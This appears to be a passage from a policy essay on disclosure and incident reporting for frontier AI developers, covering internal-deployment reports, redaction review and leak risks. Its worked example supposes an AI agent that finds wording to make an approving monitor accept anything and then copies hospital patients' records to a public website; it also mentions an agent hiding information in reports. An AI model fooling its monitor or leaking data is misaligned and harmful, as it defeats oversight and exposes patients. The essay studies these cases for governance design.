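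*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) makes the most detailed proposal for what the assessments should contain. It focuses on models that do privileged work inside a company, such as writing training code or checking other models, even if customers can use the same models. It divides the facts roughly as follows.

| Subject | Public | Regulators and trusted outsiders |
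|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores, and a broad summary of how much computing goes to internal models | Exact computing figures; links to other models before these are public |
| Use | Kinds of task, such as coding or producing training data | Where in the training process models work, and how independently |
| Safeguards | General methods for training models to behave well | Details of monitoring systems and their weaknesses |
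| Governance | A summary of the company's rules for internal models | Which employees have access, and details of audits |

One of the four disclosures they would put first is the share of changes to a developer's training process that a human expert reviews. If a company reported 95% in one quarter and 40% in the next, the regulator could ask why before anything had gone wrong. Incident reports don't allow this, because companies file them only after something has happened.

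Charnock and colleagues would require a new report after any significant change, or every 90 days if there has been none, in which case a short statement that the previous assessment still holds would be enough. This is better than a fixed timetable alone, under which a developer could start using a much more capable model the day after filing and not report it until the next deadline. But the developer decides which changes are significant, so the fixed deadline is still needed as a backstop.

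For now, developers decide which facts are public, much as the deferral clause lets Irish companies decide. Under this design, the public fields would instead be fixed in advance and published a month after each filing, and any redactions would go to the reviewer. Everything else would become public after two years unless the developer renewed its claim to confidentiality. Two years is a guess, but most of the models in an assessment will be obsolete by then.

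Charnock and colleagues also argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their published safety frameworks create a record that others can hold against them. This looks optimistic given the small fines described in the previous section. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify a report without access to the models. In one of their examples, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses that a written summary would hardly have revealed.

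### One incident under two sets of rules

Suppose a developer uses an AI agent to sort files for a hospital, and a second AI system has to approve each of the agent's actions. The agent finds wording that makes the second system approve anything, then copies patients' records to a public website. Staff notice on 8 May 2027 and believe the copying began on 1 May.

1. **10 May.** The developer files an initial report and tells the hospital which records to look for. It marks the start date as estimated.
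2. **17 May.** The index entry appears. It names the developer and the model, gives both dates, and puts the number of people affected at 1,000 to 10,000. It also shows that the developer has withheld two passages. One contains the form of words, and the other names the approval system, which other companies use too.
3. **1 June.** Old logs show that the copying began on 12 March. The developer has until 8 June to correct the index, which then shows both start dates.
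4. **9 June.** The reviewer accepts both redactions. By the same day, other developers receive a confidential warning that names the approval system but does not include the form of words.
5. **20 July.** The maker of the approval system confirms that its customers have installed a repair. The name becomes public, along with a summary of the cause.
6. **June 2029.** The reviewer tests the form of words on current models. If it no longer works, the developer has to publish it.

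The developer also wanted to withhold the start date, because it shows that nobody noticed the copying for eight weeks, but the form includes no ground for doing so.

Now suppose the law has a silent opt-out. A developer may omit any incident it considers well understood from the public record and include it in a private quarterly summary instead, without telling anyone it has done so. American surgical stapler manufacturers once had an arrangement much like this. The developer's summary for April to June contains the line "agent copied files without permission: 1".

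| Reader | Under the design | With a silent opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A full account within two days, with corrections | One line in July |
| Hospital and patients | Which records the agent copied | Nothing from this law, though privacy law may require a notice |
| Other developers | That they use an approval system with a serious flaw | Nothing |
| Researchers | How long the incident lasted and how long detection took | Nothing |
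| Developer's own staff | Whether the company reported the true dates | Nothing |
| Public | What happened, who was responsible and that something remains secret | Nothing, including that the incident happened |
| Attackers | Not the form of words | Not the form of words |

The last row shows that the silent opt-out adds little to safety, because both sets of rules keep the dangerous words secret. The silent opt-out also hides facts that would embarrass the developer or help somebody else, which leaves other companies exposed to the same flaw for longer.

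### Leaks, cost, blame and capture

A regulator that collects the details of every serious AI failure creates an attractive target for spies. Constantin notes a Financial Times report that even Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers, and a small state office is unlikely to be more secure than they are. The regulator should therefore hold as little as possible. Its specialists could read hazardous details on the developer's premises and take away only a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, so that the developer could not secretly rewrite the file later. Spies could still attack the developer, but this arrangement would not give them a new place to steal the details from.

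Pustozerova and colleagues warn about subtler attacks. Someone could attack a company to force it to file a report, then read the company's secrets in that report. A competitor could submit false reports and subtract them from the published totals to learn about a rival's incident. An AI agent that helps write reports could hide information in the text. Fixed public fields limit these attacks because they contain little information. The index should also list reports from the public separately until an official has checked them, since anyone can use a portal like California's.

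The cost of reviewing redactions depends mainly on how many there are. Suppose five developers each file 100 reports a year, somewhat more than the number of times OpenAI is said to have lost control of its agents. With three redactions per report, reviewers would have 1,500 decisions to make. One reviewer making three decisions a day for 220 days could handle 660, so three reviewers would be enough. US chemical regulators have a far longer queue, but they cover a whole industry. For developers, Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of reporting on internal models to come at the start, when a company has to list those models and set up procedures. The same is probably true of reporting incidents.

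Early publication can also lead readers to blame the wrong company. In the hospital case, a reader on 17 May might have concluded that the developer's model was entirely at fault, when another company's approval system had also failed. The index should mark causes as unknown until somebody has investigated, and give the developer space for a short reply. Sidhu and colleagues' template helps because it lets a reporter list several systems and mark each as the main contributor or a secondary one. These measures will not prevent every unfair headline, but a newspaper that hears of an incident without an index entry will have even less information.

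The reviewer is the weakest part of the design. Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge a redaction, and many have worked for a developer or hope to. A long ban on taking jobs in the industry would reduce the conflict of interest but also discourage good candidates. It would be more practical to publish how many redactions the reviewer accepts from each company, and to have a second reviewer re-decide a random tenth of cases without seeing the first decision. If the two disagreed often, or if one company won every time, outsiders would have grounds to complain. Anyone should also be able to challenge a redaction in court, as applicants for EU documents can.

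Those safeguards depend on people knowing that the reviewer exists. Constantin also relays the claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the US administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Axios compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. Nobody outside can count, compare or appeal against its officials' decisions, however good they may be.
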